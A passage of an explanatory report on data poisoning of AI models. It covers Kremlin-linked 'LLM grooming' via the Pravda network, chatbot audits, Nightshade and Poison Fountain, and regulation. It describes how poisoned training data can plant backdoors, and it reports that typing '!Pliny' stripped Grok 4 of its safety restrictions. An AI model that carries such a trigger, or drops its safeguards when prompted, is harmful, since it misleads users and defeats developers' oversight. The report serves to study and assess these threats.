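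Several observers think the network is really aimed at AI. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned of this in early 2025, but it said only that the articles were likely reaching training data. The Decoder quotes John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, who told a conference there that more diverse information "influences the training and the future AI". His remark shows that someone promoting the Kremlin's views had the idea of influencing AI training, but it isn't a statement of purpose from the people who run the network.

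DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, found that the number of English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl has roughly two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

That is still 160 times as many documents as the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But those documents all taught one response to a trigger that ordinary text didn't contain. Pravda articles cover many subjects, and on most of them they compete with a large amount of accurate reporting. Developers' filters may also remove them. DFRLab predicts that the articles will "almost certainly" skew future models, but a count of archived pages can't support that much confidence. It also says that only complete retraining can remove the effects, although Souly and colleagues removed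 a simple backdoor from Pythia almost entirely with targeted fine-tuning.

To test whether propaganda had entered a model, DFRLab used the 405-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which hadn't been trained to act as a chatbot. The researchers gave it the opening of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text. This method couldn't test the Pravda articles, because most of them appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023, so the researchers tried older propaganda.

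- Llama reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.
- It reproduced nothing from a site called Reliable Russian News, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
- It also reproduced no articles from Glassbridge, a pro-China network. Many Glassbridge pages load their text with a script that Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive had stored empty pages.

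The RT article is good evidence that propaganda can enter a large model's training data. It is much weaker evidence of deliberate poisoning, because RT may have been writing only for human readers. Completing an article from its first sentence also doesn't show that the model would present the story as true when someone asks about Ukraine.

### What chatbot audits can show

Audits of finished chatbots differ widely on how often the chatbots repeat Kremlin claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported in March 2025 that 33% of answers repeated them. The next month, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, collected 416 answers from four chatbots and found that 5% supported a false claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, using obscure ones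 designed to get past safety filters, and not separating claims a chatbot endorsed from those it flagged as false.

How often chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda in an audit depends heavily on the questions asked. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked for subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, known as data voids. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the 128 answers that each gave on contested topics. These were some of the hardest questions an auditor could pick. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports a larger automated audit, in which leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested. The rate was lower still for general questions about Ukraine, and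 when the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

None of these percentages measures poisoning, because the chatbots may have found the claims through search. Alyukov and colleagues tried to distinguish poisoning from other explanations. In their audit, 34 answers cited Pravda sites, all in response to narrow questions taken from NewsGuard or written to match obscure Pravda stories. Questions about three widely debunked claims produced no such citations. They argue that successful poisoning would have produced citations across all types of question, so a shortage of reliable sources explains the pattern better.

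That argument is weaker than it looks, because poisoning should also work best on obscure subjects, where the attacker has few honest documents to outnumber, as in Kearns and Li's theorem. A poisoned model might also repeat a claim without citing anything. Better evidence is that almost all the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, which was using OpenAI's GPT-4o at around that time. The version of ChatGPT in the audit also used GPT-4o but rarely cited Pravda. If the two products shared a model, the difference probably came from how they searched.

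Later evidence also points to search. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states were cited in 34.6% of Russian answers, compared with 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers. These citations didn't become more common as the election approached, and the study attributes the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study of 3,000 answers from five models by Demos, a British think tank. About one in six answers supported or amplified claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. Demos drew attention to propagandists who place false articles on credible-looking websites so that chatbots with web search will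 treat them as reliable.

The two routes call for different remedies. A company can immediately block a website from its chatbot's search results, but a model already trained on the site keeps what it learned. *TildeOpen LLM* therefore excluded sanctioned domains, including the Pravda network, from its training data. This takes little effort, but it misses the same claims on other sites. INSS warns that the network's content has also appeared in some language editions of Wikipedia, which developers are much less likely to exclude.

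### Campaigns that announce their own attacks

Some people say openly that they want to poison AI. In 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program for artists. It makes small changes to pictures so that an image generator trained on enough of them will confuse one subject with another, such as dogs with cats. The captions can remain correct, so this is a clean-label attack. It worked in the researchers' experiments, but nobody has shown publicly that it damaged a commercial image generator. Even if the attack never worked, the risk of poisoning could discourage companies from using artists' pictures, and an artist may be content with that.

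Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, has a broader aim. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to humanity and says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, it gives website owners links to hide in their pages. Crawlers that follow the links collect code with logic errors and other bugs, and the project promises a practically endless supply. An anonymous source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

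Even if the supply of poison is endless, little of it may reach a model. The organisers can count the websites that carry the links, and perhaps how often crawlers follow them, but they can't see what a developer later discards. Graf and colleagues found that standard filters removed most pages with planted comments, even though the filters weren't designed to detect poison. Landymore notes that companies may be able to remove Poison Fountain's data easily.

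The campaign's goal of making models worse at programming in general is also difficult to achieve. In the experiments on image classifiers, overall performance was much harder to damage than the answer to one chosen input. Bad code has no special trigger, so it competes with all the working code in the training set. Showing an effect would require training two models that differed only in whether their training data included the campaign's data. If a new model merely wrote worse code than the last one, that could have many other causes.

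Campaigners benefit from seeming effective because success attracts publicity and new members. Government propagandists do too. Alyukov and colleagues note that the people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. Developers benefit when attacks seem ineffective, so their claims that an attack failed deserve caution too unless they publish the evidence.

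After xAI released its Grok 4 model in 2025, users reported that typing "!Pliny" removed the model's safety restrictions. Pliny is a well-known author of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Lakera, a company that sells AI security products, thinks the likely cause is that Grok's training data contained many jailbreaks posted on the social network X. If so, the posts created something close to a backdoor. But Grok can also search X, so it might have looked the jailbreaks up. There was no organised campaign, and the people who posted the jailbreaks may only have wanted to share them with one another.

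### Why a short list is weak evidence of safety

Backdoors are designed to go unnoticed. Microsoft points out that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. A company that sees strange behaviour may blame an ordinary bug. Even if it suspects poisoning, it has to find the poisoned examples in a very large dataset, and it may prefer not to publish what it finds. Outsiders can rarely investigate because developers seldom release their training data.

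A hypothetical calculation shows how much these obstacles could hide. Suppose attackers had poisoned 50 models, and each victim had a one-in-five chance of noticing, the same chance of then tracing the problem to the training data, and the same chance of then publishing the result. Each attack would have a 0.8% chance of becoming a confirmed public case, and there would be about a 67% chance that none of the 50 did.

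If someone had made Gmail block most legitimate mail, as Nelson and colleagues did to SpamBayes, users would have complained within hours. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence that large, lasting availability attacks on popular services are rare. It is very weak evidence that attacks on a single target, or backdoors that nobody has triggered yet, are also rare.

Security companies sometimes support claims about data poisoning with evidence other than real-world poisoning attacks. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* argues that the threat is no longer theoretical and cites two examples. In May 2026, researchers found malware in the most popular trending repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In an experiment, replacing 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation harmed a model. The first example doesn't require poisoned training data, since malware in a repository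 attacks the computers of people who download it, and the second took place only in an experiment.

### What practitioners report

Surveys can measure how worried people are about poisoning much more easily than how often it happens. Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Most said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. When asked which attack would affect them most, the organisations named poisoning most often, and the researchers suggested that Tay might be the reason. These answers reflect preparedness and concern, and a well-publicised incident can raise concern widely without any increase in attacks. Microsoft, which ran the study, was also Tay's developer and a seller of security products.

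*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse et al., 2023) surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks they had experienced as well as attacks they feared. Asking about experience is a better way to estimate how common poisoning is, but a sample of 139 can easily miss a rare event. If none of the respondents had seen a poisoning attack, the true rate among similar practitioners could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. Respondents also can't report attacks they never noticed, and people who agree to answer questions about AI security may know more about it than most.

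In a review written in or after May 2026, Vectra AI found that none of the surveys or analysts' reports it checked gave a figure for how often poisoning occurs. Vectra AI sells security software, so it would have had good reason to publish an alarming figure if it had found one. Anyone who quotes a percentage for poisoning attacks should be able to show what respondents were asked, because a question about "AI security incidents" could also cover prompt injection, stolen passwords and leaked data.

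A more useful survey would ask separately whether an organisation had found suspicious training examples, whether a model had trained on them, and how the model's behaviour had changed. It would also ask what checks the organisation runs, because a report of no poisoning is stronger evidence from a company that scans every dataset than from one that has never looked.

### What official bodies ask for

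Official bodies also lack good figures on how common poisoning is, and none of the three main documents from the United States and Europe requires a guarantee against it.

Developers can use the 2025 report by Vassilev and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to decide which attacks to consider, but it creates no legal duties. Following it doesn't establish that a model can withstand any particular amount of poison, and Vassilev and colleagues concede that people use most defences because they seem to work.

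In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends steps such as recording where data came from, using digital signatures and checking that files haven't changed. These steps are voluntary and don't catch data that was poisoned from the start.

The European Union's AI Act goes further because it is binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It explicitly covers data poisoning: where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks meant to manipulate the training data. The law doesn't set a poison budget that a system must withstand or a maximum success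 rate for attacks. A provider could presumably offer a certificate as evidence of compliance, but Article 15 doesn't require one.

Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models.

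The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. This could eventually reveal some poisoning cases, but the duty covers only serious harm, such as deaths or the disruption of critical infrastructure. It would not cover a spam filter that lets one fraudster's messages through, and a provider that never traces a failure to its training data would not report it as poisoning.
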